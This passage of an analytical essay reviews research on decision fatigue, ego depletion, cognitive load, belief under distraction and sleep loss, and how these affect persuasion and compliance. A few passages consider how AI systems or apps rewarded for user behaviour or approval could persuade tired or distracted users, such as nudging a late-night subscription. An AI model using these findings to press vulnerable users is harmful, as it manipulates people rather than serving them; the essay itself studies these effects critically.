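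His standard also undermines some of his earlier case. *Beyond limited resources* relies heavily on the same kind of experiment, and even cites, as a problem for the resource theory, a study in which one minute of mental effort had later consequences. If brief tasks have little or no effect, we can't learn much about the cause of that effect from experiments on whether cigarettes or prayer can cancel it.

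Both sides now describe tired people as unwilling to exert effort rather than unable to. Inzlicht and Schmeichel acknowledge this agreement, and add that the remaining question, whether people hold back to save a resource or to balance competing goals, is hard to test. They also admit that there is little direct evidence that effort leads to later failure by changing motivation. Air traffic controllers are a difficult case for their account, because controllers badly want to avoid mistakes, but their attention still flags and they need compulsory breaks. Inzlicht and Schmeichel reply that people become less motivated to do even vital tasks as other goals become more pressing. If so, there may be a point in a long shift when no realistic incentive would keep a controller attentive, and unwillingness would then be hard to tell from inability.

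### Doctors, judges and nurses

In the hospital studies that both men cite, the exertion lasts for hours and the decisions are real. Much of this research concerns decision fatigue. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up.

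Hand washing is the largest case. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, analysed 13.7 million occasions when 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. They estimated that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary from a US health agency, gives compliance as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last.

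Some of the decline could come from workload. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* reports that compliance stayed near 40% until staff faced 30 occasions an hour, then fell by about one point for each additional occasion. Busy periods also involved more doctors, who cleaned their hands less often than nurses did. If the end of a shift is busier, or different staff are at the bedside, compliance will fall even if nobody is tired. But Dai and colleagues also found that caregivers complied more after a longer break between shifts, which workload explains less well.

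Baumeister describes antibiotic prescribing as tired doctors giving in to patients, which would make it closer to persuasion. A 2014 study by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues covered 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians for respiratory infections, according to The Hospitalist's *Ego depletion in the clinic*. Fox News reported that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. The absolute change was smaller, with the rate for illnesses that don't call for antibiotics rising from about 30% at 1 p.m. to nearly 35% at 4 p.m. Prescription records don't show whether the patient asked for the drug, so the rise may not reflect pressure from patients.

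*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* found no such trend in antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors did grant less sick leave as the day went on and sent more patients to emergency care towards the end. The paper attributes both changes to fatigue, but sick leave may have fallen because soldiers who wake up ill go to the doctor first thing. Fatigue is also a very flexible explanation if it can account for both prescribing more antibiotics and refusing more sick leave.

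The best-known field study also found more refusals as sessions went on. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards, mostly on requests for parole. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, with breaks for a snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then returned to about 65% after each break. Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

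This interpretation requires the order of cases to be arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argue that it was, because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing what was coming next. Critics proposed two ways in which scheduling could imitate fatigue:

- Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued in 2011 that prisoners heard soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If lawyers help, success rates will fall through a session however alert the judge is.
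- Andreas Glöckner argued in 2016 that judges may aim to finish a session by a certain time. Since favourable rulings take longer, a judge who is short of time may deal only with cases that promise to be quick, most of which will be refusals.

Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as refusals, which makes the time-pressure explanation more plausible. Nearly half of the refusals were postponements, and a judge who put off a complicated case because lunch was near would be recorded as having rejected it.

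In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) tested these objections on newly collected data from the same setting. The team includes two of the original researchers. They again found that judges refused more requests the further they were from their last break, though the pattern was weaker. It held among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and 11 other recorded characteristics did not vary with the order of cases. They found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. The order effect looks real but smaller than the famous figures. Its cause remains open, and Meier and colleagues mention hunger and bad mood as possibilities alongside fatigue from making choices.

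If fatigue is the cause, a request would succeed late in the day only when agreeing is the easy answer, as it may be for a doctor whose patient expects a prescription. Fatigue does not make people more compliant in general, since the prisoners were also asking for something and did worse with a tired judge. It would therefore help an app whose next video starts by itself and hinder one that asks its user to fill in a form.

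Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a study to avoid the scheduling problem. One of them, Emil Persson, had earlier found that the share of orthopaedic patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% between the first and last appointments of a half-day shift. The team preregistered its analysis of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a scale from 0 to 4.

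Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Fatigue could explain the rise, but people who ring at midnight may well be sicker than morning callers, and the local clinic is closed. To separate tiredness from time of day, Andersson and colleagues compared nurses on two shifts that overlap in the afternoon. Nurses on the early shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the late shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. The team also compared calls just before and just after a break in a run of intense work.

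They expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to fall back more often on their usual rating for that type of complaint. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. In the overlap period, which provided 9,648 calls for the main test, tired nurses gave higher urgency ratings by a d of only 0.05, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.10. Around breaks, both differences were the opposite of what they predicted.

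Andersson and colleagues report that, in all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under decision fatigue. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against decision fatigue, because the alternative hypothesis allowed for effects far larger than a scale from 0 to 4 could register, and such a comparison favours "no effect" whenever the true effect is small. The interval is a better guide. It excludes the effect size the study aimed to detect (d = 0.20) but is compatible with a slight tendency towards caution.

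The study also did not directly measure how tired the nurses felt. They worked with decision-support software, which may have kept their judgments steady. In the overlap test, even the tired group had worked for only six and a half hours, in the daytime, so the result may not hold for someone who has been awake for eighteen hours after a short night's sleep.

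## Cognitive load and distraction while a message is heard

Unlike fatigue, which builds up over hours, cognitive load starts and stops with the task that causes it, so it is easy to study. Experimenters can play the same message to everyone, give half the listeners a second task, and attribute any difference in persuasion to the load. In these experiments, distraction sometimes makes people agree more and sometimes makes them agree less.

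### Arguments and cues

The usual explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. Elaboration is careful thinking about what a message says. *Let Me Think about It* (Valli and Nai, 2022) explains that, in this model, people who are both able and motivated to think take a "central route" and judge the arguments on their merits. People who lack the ability or the motivation take a "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as their own mood or the speaker's standing or attractiveness.

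Cognitive load, such as a distracting task, should make weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so, because it leaves listeners less able to think about a message. People resist persuasion partly by counterarguing, or producing objections to a message while receiving it. According to Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, objections arise when people compare a message with what they already believe and notice a conflict. This takes attention, but so does noticing that an argument is good. Listeners who think hard come up mostly with reasons to agree with a strong argument and mostly with objections to a weak one. Distraction reduces whichever thoughts they would have had.

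Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested this prediction in two experiments in 1976. Students listened to a message about university tuition fees while keeping track of Xs that flashed on a screen, and more frequent flashes made the task more distracting. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook summary, describes the results for a message in favour of cutting fees. Mildly distracted students agreed with the cut if the arguments were strong and disagreed if they were weak. The strength of the arguments made no difference to whether highly distracted students agreed.

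Most students would presumably like to pay less, yet weak arguments turned the mildly distracted ones against the idea. Under heavy distraction, weak arguments no longer had this effect, and strong arguments lost their advantage. The textbook describes the change as a switch to the peripheral route, but less attention to arguments doesn't by itself show that students relied on cues instead. To show that, an experimenter would also have to vary a cue, for instance by attributing the same message to an expert or a schoolchild.

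Cues can also work against a persuader. Fransen and colleagues describe dismissing the source as a low-effort alternative to counterarguing, because it requires judging only the source. They add that people trust commercial sources less than they trust other consumers. Someone half watching television may therefore reject an offer because it is an advertisement, without considering whether the offer is good. Warning people that a persuasive message is coming also helps them resist, especially if the warning comes early enough for them to prepare objections. An offer that appears in the middle of a programme doesn't give them time to do this.

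Valli and Nai studied several kinds of resistance together. They asked 528 Americans about a proposal that parties should voluntarily put forward women in at least 30% of contested congressional races, then showed each of them a politician's arguments against their view. No single form of resistance did much to protect people's opinions, but their overall effort to resist did, and it was more effective among those who thought more carefully. This fits the model, but Valli and Nai did not assign anyone to be distracted, and the careful thinkers may also have known or cared more about the subject.

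### Believing first and doubting later

The elaboration likelihood model is about how people weigh arguments. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that cognitive load affects something more basic, whether people can disbelieve a single statement. He took the idea from a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people understand a statement before they accept or reject it, while Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves believing it and that any rejection comes afterwards.

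In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) derived testable predictions from Spinoza's and Descartes's views of belief. On their version of Spinoza's view, the mind labels only the statements it has rejected and treats the rest as true. Rejection takes effort, so an interruption should leave some false statements unlabelled and therefore believed. It should not affect true statements, which need no label. On the Cartesian view, the mind labels both true and false statements, so an interruption should harm memory for both.

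In the first experiment, people read supposed translations from the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true or false. On some trials, another task interrupted them as they took in the answer. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay on this research, reports that in a later memory test, interruption reduced correct answers about false statements from 55% to 35% but made little difference for true statements (55% without interruption and 58% with it).

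Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then tested the effect on a decision, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants played a judge and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. One false detail was that the robber had a gun, according to Marsh and Yang's *Believing Things That Are Not True* (2017). The false details made the crime worse in one report and milder in the other. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Everyone then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years.

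| Second task | Average sentence when false details made the crime worse | Average sentence when they made it milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for the digit 5 | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| None | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

Load made the false details count about five times as much. The distracted judges gave longer sentences in one case and slightly shorter ones in the other, so load did not simply make people harsher. In a third experiment, on how much people liked a college student, time pressure had a similar effect to load.

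The distracted judges also misremembered more false statements as true, but remembered true statements as well as the other judges did. This supports Spinoza's view less than it seems to, because the digit task coincided only with the false statements and so was unlikely to impair memory for the true ones.

### Three objections to Gilbert's account

Some false statements are easy to reject even under load. According to *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019), Uri Hasson and colleagues reported in 2005 that they could reproduce Gilbert's pattern only with statements that reveal little when false. For example, learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work reveals almost nothing about them, whereas learning that someone is not liberal suggests that they are conservative, which people can remember instead of the rejected statement. In 2009, Tobias Richter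 and colleagues found the pattern for claims that people knew little about, such as that toothpaste contains sulphur, but not for claims they could immediately check against what they knew, such as that soft soap is edible.

The second objection is that distracted people may be guessing. Street and Richardson (2015) found in *Descartes versus Spinoza* that people who had to judge at once whether a speaker was truthful leaned towards "true", as Gilbert would predict. This early leaning disappeared when people could also answer that they were unsure. That study had no second task, so Street and Kingstone (2016) added one in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*. They showed 82 students silent eight-second clips of people speaking, each followed by the word "Truth" or "Lie". On some trials a tone sounded just after the word appeared, and the students had to press a key as fast as they could. Later,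 they tried to remember who had lied. Students who had to choose between truth and lie showed a bias towards "truth" for the interrupted clips. Those who could also say "unsure" showed no such bias, although they used that answer only about 10% of the time.

Guessing can produce Gilbert's pattern even if distraction harms memory for true and false statements equally. Suppose that undistracted people remember whether a statement was true or false 60% of the time, and otherwise guess at random. They will label 80% of each kind correctly. Now suppose that distraction cuts memory to 40% for both kinds, and that people who can't remember guess "true" two times in three. They will still label 80% of the true statements correctly (40% from memory and 40% by guessing), but only 60% of the false ones (40% from memory and 20% by guessing).

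Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guesses of this sort. In their first experiment, 65 students learned whether trivia statements were true, false or uncertain. Half of them also had to respond to pictures of a mother or little brother interrupting their study. The interruptions lowered correct answers from 85% to 77% for true statements and from 89% to 77% for false ones. A second experiment, with 86 students, returned to the Hopi translations, and the raw scores reproduced Gilbert's pattern. But once the model accounted for guessing, load had harmed memory only for "true" labels, the reverse of his prediction. In both experiments, people under load were more inclined to guess "true".

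Whether a distracted person believes a claim or only guesses that it is true may matter little to someone trying to influence them, if they act on it either way. But if they are guessing, distraction could make them more likely to judge a claim true or more likely to judge it false, depending on the situation. Street and Kingstone argue that people usually guess "true" because most people tell the truth most of the time. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to judge their statements as lies. Plausibility also matters. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and less often when they were implausible.

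The last objection concerns the prison sentences themselves. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) repeated the crime-report experiment twice with students in Brussels. In the first version, 74 people listened to reports in which one voice gave true information and another gave false information. Half of them also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). Counting impaired their memory for all kinds of statements, but the false details affected both groups' judgments about equally. The difference between judgments of the two criminals had an effect size (d) of 0.48 with the counting task and 0.57 without it.

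The second version, with 43 people, was closer to the original and used coloured text and a digit task. The gap was 1.35 under load and 1.00 without it. This difference was in the same direction as Gilbert's result but not statistically significant, and a sample of 43 could easily miss a real effect. Participants also responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so many may have mostly given up on the task meant to distract them. Together, the two experiments are good evidence against an effect as large as the one in 1993, but not against a modest one.

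Pantazi and colleagues were more struck by the people who had no second task to distract them but still used information they had been told to ignore. In a further experiment, the tendency to remember false statements as true shrank when people read them one at a time instead of as part of a story. Paying full attention may therefore protect people less against a well-told falsehood than Gilbert's results suggested.

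His account still has defenders. *Belief*, a recent philosophical paper, cites the 1993 sentences as evidence that information accepted under load works as a belief, because people draw further conclusions from it. That argument relies on the result that Pantazi and colleagues could not reproduce.

### Headlines in a hurry

In these experiments, the researchers told people which statements were false, but news readers usually have to work that out for themselves. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* reports a study in which people judged real headlines on their phones over the course of the day. When they had only seven seconds to read, they rated false news as more accurate than they did without a time limit, but their ratings of true news did not change.

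Some hurried readers chose the middle of the scale, as they might if they were guessing, but more of them also rated false headlines as somewhat or extremely likely to be accurate. An "unsure" option removed the effect in Street and Kingstone's experiment, but a neutral answer did not remove it here. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because being short of time differs from doing a second task.

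A second task had no such effect in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. Participants judged headlines about COVID-19, some of them while holding digits in memory. The load made the work harder, since they recalled fewer digits and took longer over the headlines, but they were no more likely to accept false ones. They may have made up for the load by reading more slowly, which people can't do under a seven-second limit.

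### When load helps the persuader

Cognitive load is most likely to increase persuasion when the arguments are weak, the cues are favourable and the listener can't slow down. It should also increase persuasion more if the claim is plausible and unfamiliar. Load may reduce persuasion if the arguments are strong or the listener distrusts the source from the start.

The offer of a free month probably meets most of the conditions for yielding for the woman with the television on, because it is plausible, needs only one tap, and uses the attractive word "free". With the television off, she might have remembered that she hardly uses the app, or that free trials often turn into paid subscriptions. But if the paid version would have suited her, and the offer had taken three paragraphs to explain why, the television would have made her less likely to accept.

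The same reasoning applies to conversations with AI systems. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, filling a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions. If those facts persuade because people think about them, a distracted user should be harder to persuade with good evidence and slower to notice bad evidence. Typing may weaken both effects, since users can usually read and reply at their own pace, which is harder with a voice assistant that keeps talking.

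## Ego depletion and resistance to persuasion

Most experiments on ego depletion end with a puzzle or a reaction-time test. A smaller group, many of them by consumer researchers, end with a persuasive message or a request. The researchers expect depleted people to yield more, for reasons that come down to three premises:

1. Resisting a persuasive message takes counterarguing.
2. Counterarguing takes self-control.
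3. Self-control runs down with use.

The multi-lab studies support the third premise only for long exertion. Even if a few minutes of effort did weaken self-control, depleted people could still resist persuasion if they could do so without counterarguing, or if counterarguing took little self-control.

### Does counterarguing take self-control?

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, argue that resisting persuasion takes self-control, because someone who rejects a message has to think of contradictory information and apply it. Their participants did either a depleting or an easier version of a letter-crossing task, then read a message in favour of a policy they disliked. The depleted group resisted less, mainly when the arguments were specious. Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, add that the depleted group produced fewer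 counterarguments.

Burkley (2008), in *The role of self-control in resistance to persuasion*, tested the link in reverse, by checking whether resisting a message leaves people with less self-control. In the first of four studies, people who had resisted a message gave up sooner on impossible anagrams. But concluding from this drop in persistence that resistance uses self-control depends on the third premise. If brief effort barely affects later performance, the drop needs some other explanation and isn't evidence of what counterarguing requires.

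The experiments on cognitive load are better evidence, but they show that counterarguing takes attention, not that it takes self-control. Counterarguing needs self-control only when agreeing is the easier response and the reader has to override it. That may be the case for a plausible claim about an unfamiliar product, but objecting may come more naturally when the reader already dislikes the policy being proposed.

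### Weak arguments or strong ones

Wheeler and colleagues found that depletion made weak arguments more persuasive. Wan, Rucker and colleagues (2010) note in *The Effect of Regulatory Depletion on Attitude Certainty* that depletion made no difference to strong arguments in that research. In her fourth study, Burkley found nearly the opposite, with depletion increasing persuasion mainly when the arguments were strong.

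Distraction should also make strong arguments less persuasive, but neither study reports this, so neither result quite fits distraction. If depletion has an effect, it may make people less able to object to an argument more than it makes them less able to understand it.

The two findings are compatible if depletion matters only for arguments that are moderately hard to rebut. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of difficulty, a rested reader can rebut arguments up to 6 and a depleted reader only up to 4. Depletion then makes only arguments rated 5 or 6 more persuasive, because both readers can rebut a 3 and neither can rebut an 8. If the specious arguments in the first experiment were a 5 and the strong ones an 8, depletion would help only the specious ones. If Burkley's weak arguments were a 3 and her strong ones a 5, it would help only the strong ones.

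The two results could be reconciled because each team decides for itself which arguments to call weak or strong. Burkley's explanation, that strong arguments take more effort to resist, also fits. But this reconciliation was proposed after the results were known, and it could explain almost any pair of results. To test it, researchers would have to measure beforehand how hard each argument is to rebut, then use arguments from the whole range.

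Chance is a simpler explanation. Showing that depletion makes one kind of argument more persuasive but not another takes about four times as many people as showing the effect for the first kind alone. If the effect is medium-sized (d = 0.5), a study needs about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 500 for the same chance of detecting a difference between weak and strong arguments. Experiments in this field rarely have close to 500 participants.

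Caldas, Iglesias and colleagues varied depletion and argument strength in a study of 128 volunteers, mostly students, on a Brazilian campus. Participants did the letter-"e" task on paper, with up to five minutes for the first page. They then read weak or strong arguments for a compulsory test at the end of every degree. Strong arguments produced more agreement, but depletion had no significant effect with either kind of argument.

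This is weak evidence against the earlier studies. Only 21% of participants opposed the test before reading the arguments, so most had little reason to resist. Caldas and colleagues also did not check whether the harder rules had depleted anyone.

### Requests, favours and compliments

Fennis and colleagues studied requests rather than arguments. Charities and salespeople often make a small request before the main one, which makes people more likely to agree to the main one. Fennis and colleagues propose that responding to the first request depletes self-control, so people then rely on rules of thumb, such as returning favours, agreeing with likeable people or acting consistently.

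In their first experiment, Fennis and colleagues asked 39 students to keep a food diary for two weeks. Of those who had first answered 20 questions about their eating habits, 74% agreed, compared with 40% of those who received only the main request. The students who had answered the questions also produced fewer arguments against their own opinion on tuition fees (an average of 3.11, compared with 4.15). The researchers take this as a sign of depletion. But arguing against one's own opinion is almost the reverse of resisting persuasion, which usually means defending that opinion.

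In a follow-up, 46 people on the street either answered eight questions about health and lifestyle or gave directions. Both conversations lasted about two and a half minutes. Those who answered questions then spent 62 seconds on an impossible tracing puzzle, compared with 142 seconds for those who gave directions (d = 1.18). In the multi-lab study led by Vohs, one of the same researchers, 15 minutes of crossing out letters produced an effect of 0.12 on similar puzzles. Depletion is unlikely to explain an effect ten times as large after a sixth of the time. People may have given up on the puzzle sooner because they wanted to get away from a stranger who had just asked them personal questions.

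In another experiment, 37 students answered ten hard or ten easy questions about the tax authority, then did a Stroop task. On average, those who got the hard questions responded more slowly (1.46 seconds against 1.24) and volunteered for more future studies (2.28 against 0.95, out of ten). Slower students also tended to volunteer more, which Fennis and colleagues interpret as depletion causing compliance. The experiment can't establish that, because students weren't assigned to be slow. Those who took the questions most seriously might have been both slower on the Stroop task and more willing to help.

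Two more experiments tested how depleted people respond to a request with or without a cue to agree. In one, 108 students crossed out letters. The experimenter then excused some of them from a dull maths test, as a favour, before asking everyone how long they would volunteer as research assistants. In the other, 100 students traced figures for four minutes, either normally or with their weaker hand while watching it in a mirror. Some received a compliment on their tracing before they were asked to take part in future studies.

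| Request | Cue | Depleted | Not depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time volunteered | Favour | 96 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Time volunteered | None | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Share who agreed | Compliment | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| Share who agreed | None | 70.8% | 87.5% |

Depletion alone did not make people more compliant in either experiment. Among all 100 students who traced figures, 80% of the depleted group and 76% of the others agreed. Depletion seemed to matter only when the students had received a favour or a compliment.

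Even that result could arise without any loss of self-control, because the cues may have been stronger for the depleted students. A dull maths test is a worse prospect for someone who has just struggled with complicated rules, so being excused from it is a bigger favour and deserves more in return. Praise for tracing in a mirror is also more believable than praise for tracing normally, which almost anyone can do.

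If depletion makes people rely on cues, it should also make them more likely to refuse when the cues favour refusal. Janssen and Fennis (2017), in *Mindless resistance to persuasion*, report this effect in four experiments. People with low self-control complied less than others when the person asking had broken the norm of returning favours. They liked an advertised product less when the advertisement carried a disclaimer, and responded more negatively to a message when they learned that other people had rejected it.

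These results count against the premise that resistance requires counterarguing. A person can refuse because the requester was rude or because nobody else is buying, without examining the arguments. The experiments don't guarantee that the effect is real, since they belong to the same research tradition as the studies they qualify, but they do show that researchers in that tradition no longer expect depletion to make people yield in general. A designer who wanted to protect tired users could apply the same idea by putting a clear reason for caution next to an offer, which would take users less effort to consider than working out their own objections.

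### Changed attitudes, unchanged behaviour

Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood (2018), in *When attitudes and habits don’t correspond*, measured both what depleted people thought and what they did after a message. In each of three studies, the depleted group had up to six minutes to copy a paragraph in English, their second language, with their weaker hand and without using the space bar or the letter "e". The other group copied a Hebrew paragraph normally.

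The 98 students in Study 1, all meat eaters, then watched a four-minute video in favour of a vegan diet. Depleted students rated veganism 6.36 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.51 for the others (d = 0.45). In a task presented as a separate study, everyone then chose a restaurant for the chance to win a free meal. Similar shares of depleted students (48%) and the others (52%) chose a vegan restaurant.

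Everyone in Study 1 saw the video, so depletion might have changed attitudes to veganism without any persuasion. In Study 2, 104 students therefore watched either a six-minute film about kindness or a film about beautiful places. They could then donate part of their 15-shekel payment (about $4) to help graduate students pay for research.

| Film | Group | Attitude to helping others (1 to 9) | Donation (shekels) |
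|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Depleted | 8.14 | 2.86 |
| Kindness | Not depleted | 7.31 | 4.83 |
| Beautiful places | Depleted | 6.88 | 2.90 |
| Beautiful places | Not depleted | 7.45 | 2.35 |

After the film about kindness, depleted students valued helping more than the others did but gave less. Among students who were not depleted, those who saw the film gave about twice as much as those who did not, although their attitudes were no more favourable.

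Itzchakov and colleagues suspected that depleted people fall back on habit, so they measured habits in Study 3. After the typing task, 137 students read a dietitian's article about the dangers of sugar. Depleted students had a worse opinion of sugar than the others (d = 0.49), but 67% of them chose a sugared drink in a supposed taste test, compared with 58% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Depleted students also described their chosen drink as more habitual (d = 0.40). Among the 85 students who chose a sugared drink, those with a stronger habit drank more, but only in the depleted group.

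The evidence for habit is weaker than the evidence that attitudes and behaviour diverged. The analysis of how much people drank was only just significant (p = 0.04). Students also rated their habits after drinking, and someone who has just picked a cola may be inclined to call it their usual choice. In Study 2, Itzchakov and colleagues did not measure habit, but suggest that keeping one's earnings is the habitual response.

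Wan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which depletion changed behaviour but not attitudes. In their first experiment, 54 students in Hong Kong wrote down their thoughts for six minutes, and the depleted group had to avoid thinking of a white bear. Everyone was then told that their opinion was especially important and given 30 seconds to read an advertisement for a new cracker. Depleted students liked the cracker about as much as the others but were more certain of their opinion (5.98 against 4.88 on a nine-point scale). Among those with a favourable opinion, 83% of depleted students bought a pack for about a dollar, compared with 55% of the others.

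Wan and colleagues suggest that depleted people mistake the strain of reading for careful thought and so trust their conclusions more. These students had to pay for the cracker, so the result is hard to reconcile with a habit of holding on to money. The cracker was a small treat, whereas donating and giving up sugar are closer to duties, so Inzlicht and Schmeichel's theory that effort shifts people from "have-to" to "want-to" goals would predict both results. But the gap in purchases was only about six people out of 45, and the comparison left out students whose attitudes were not favourable. Because the researchers made this selection after depleting people, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

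If Itzchakov and colleagues are right, a system rewarded for users' behaviour should gain little from trying to persuade depleted users to do something new. It would do better to prompt what they already tend to do. If the woman on the sofa scrolls most nights, an app doesn't have to persuade her that scrolling is worthwhile. A system rewarded for users' stated agreement or approval has more to gain from persuasion, because her opinion may shift even if her habits don't. A test that only asks users for their opinions could therefore exaggerate how much depletion changes what they do, and a test of new behaviour could miss the change in opinion.

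In the student thesis *Are you in for the long run?*, Boom (2009) found that depletion affected people's attitudes and compliance less once they had recovered. By morning the woman may find the free month less appealing, but a single tap at 1 a.m. could already have committed her to a subscription.

### Small samples and short tasks

The experiments with a known sample size and a direct test of persuasion or compliance give mixed results.

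| Experiment | Depleting task | People | Attitudes of depleted group | Compliance or behaviour of depleted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennis and colleagues, favour | Crossing out letters | 108 | Not tested | More time volunteered, only after a favour |
| Fennis and colleagues, compliment | Mirror tracing, 4 minutes | 100 | Not tested | More agreement, only after a compliment |
| Wan and colleagues, first experiment | Suppressing a thought, 6 minutes | 54 | No clear difference | More purchases |
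| Itzchakov and colleagues, Study 1 | Awkward typing, up to 6 minutes | 98 | More persuaded | No clear difference |
| Itzchakov and colleagues, Study 2 | Same | 104 | More persuaded | Smaller donations after the film |
| Itzchakov and colleagues, Study 3 | Same | 137 | More persuaded | No clear difference |
| Caldas and colleagues | Crossing out letters, two pages | 128 | No clear difference | Not tested |

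These tasks are all short, like those that had little or no effect in the first three multi-lab studies. The letter task is much the same as the one that 20 of Vohs's laboratories used. The early persuasion studies by Wheeler, Burkley and Fennis were among the 198 tests in the 2010 meta-analysis, so the suspicion of selective publication applies to them too.

If six minutes of typing affects attitudes about as much as short tasks affected performance in the 2021 studies (d of about 0.1), an experiment the size of Itzchakov and colleagues' first study would produce a significant effect in the expected direction only about 7% of the time. They found one in all three of their studies. Either brief effort affects persuasion much more than it affects performance, or luck or choices in the analysis helped produce these results.

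Depletion might affect persuasion more than it affects performance on laboratory tasks. Participants in a laboratory task know they are supposed to do well, and they can often make up for tiredness by trying harder. Participants watching a video about veganism aren't asked to find its flaws, and they lose nothing if they don't challenge a bad argument. If depletion makes people less willing to exert effort, they should cut back first on optional effort, such as counterarguing. But depleted participants in these studies usually reported more effort and difficulty as well as tiredness, and Itzchakov and colleagues combined all three in one score, so we can't tell from their check whether six minutes of typing had tired anyone or had only been unpleasant.

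The obvious next step is to test persuasion after the long tasks that worked in 2025. No preregistered experiment appears to have tried to persuade people after half an hour or more of demanding work. About 290 people would be enough to detect an effect on attitudes as large as the 2025 effect on holding back a response, but settling the dispute over weak and strong arguments would take more than 1,100. The belief that a hard day's work makes people easier to persuade is still an extrapolation, because the good evidence on long exertion comes from key-pressing tasks and the persuasion studies used exertion too short to be convincing.

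## Sleep loss, advice and false information

Experiments on sleep loss avoid the main weakness of the depletion studies, because a night without sleep is known to impair people. But in most of these experiments, participants stay awake for 24 hours or more, which few people do on an ordinary weeknight.

In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to stay awake all night or sleep normally. The next morning, the typical sleepless participant took 503 milliseconds to react to a letter on a phone screen and solved 8.0 sums a minute, compared with 474 milliseconds and 8.8 sums for the typical rested participant. The sleepless group also did worse on tests of word memory and working memory, but there was no clear effect on the Stroop task.

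The sleepless group generally knew that they were doing worse. Participants rated their own performance after each test, and 51% of the sleepless group's ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% of the rested group's. But both groups judged their own standing poorly. The sleepless group correctly placed themselves above or below the median 55% of the time and the rested group 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. People who feel impaired but don't know how badly have a reason to rely on others.

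### Advice about flight distances

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, tested whether sleep-deprived people rely more on others. They randomly assigned 96 students to 24 hours awake or a normal night's sleep, then asked them to estimate the flight distances between 30 pairs of European cities. After each first estimate, the students saw an adviser's estimate and gave a final one.

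The students believed they had drawn two advisers at random from 100 earlier participants, one ranked 52nd for accuracy and the other 7th, but the researchers had fixed the draw. The mediocre adviser was off by 55% on average and the good one by 16%.

Häusser and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

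weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a student first says 400 km, the adviser says 500 km and the student settles on 450 km, the weight is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

On average, sleepless students moved 43% of the way toward the adviser's estimate, and rested students moved 34%. The gap was clear for the mediocre adviser (d = 0.78) but smaller and not statistically significant for the good one (d = 0.32).

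| Adviser | Students | Weight of advice | Fall in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 52nd | Sleepless | 0.34 | 4.7 |
| Ranked 52nd | Rested | 0.22 | 8.3 |
| Ranked 7th | Sleepless | 0.53 | 26.9 |
| Ranked 7th | Rested | 0.47 | 19.9 |

The sleepless students' first estimates were slightly worse than the rested students' (off by 52% against 46%), but following the good adviser helped them catch up, and both groups ended up off by about 23%. The mediocre adviser did not help them catch up.

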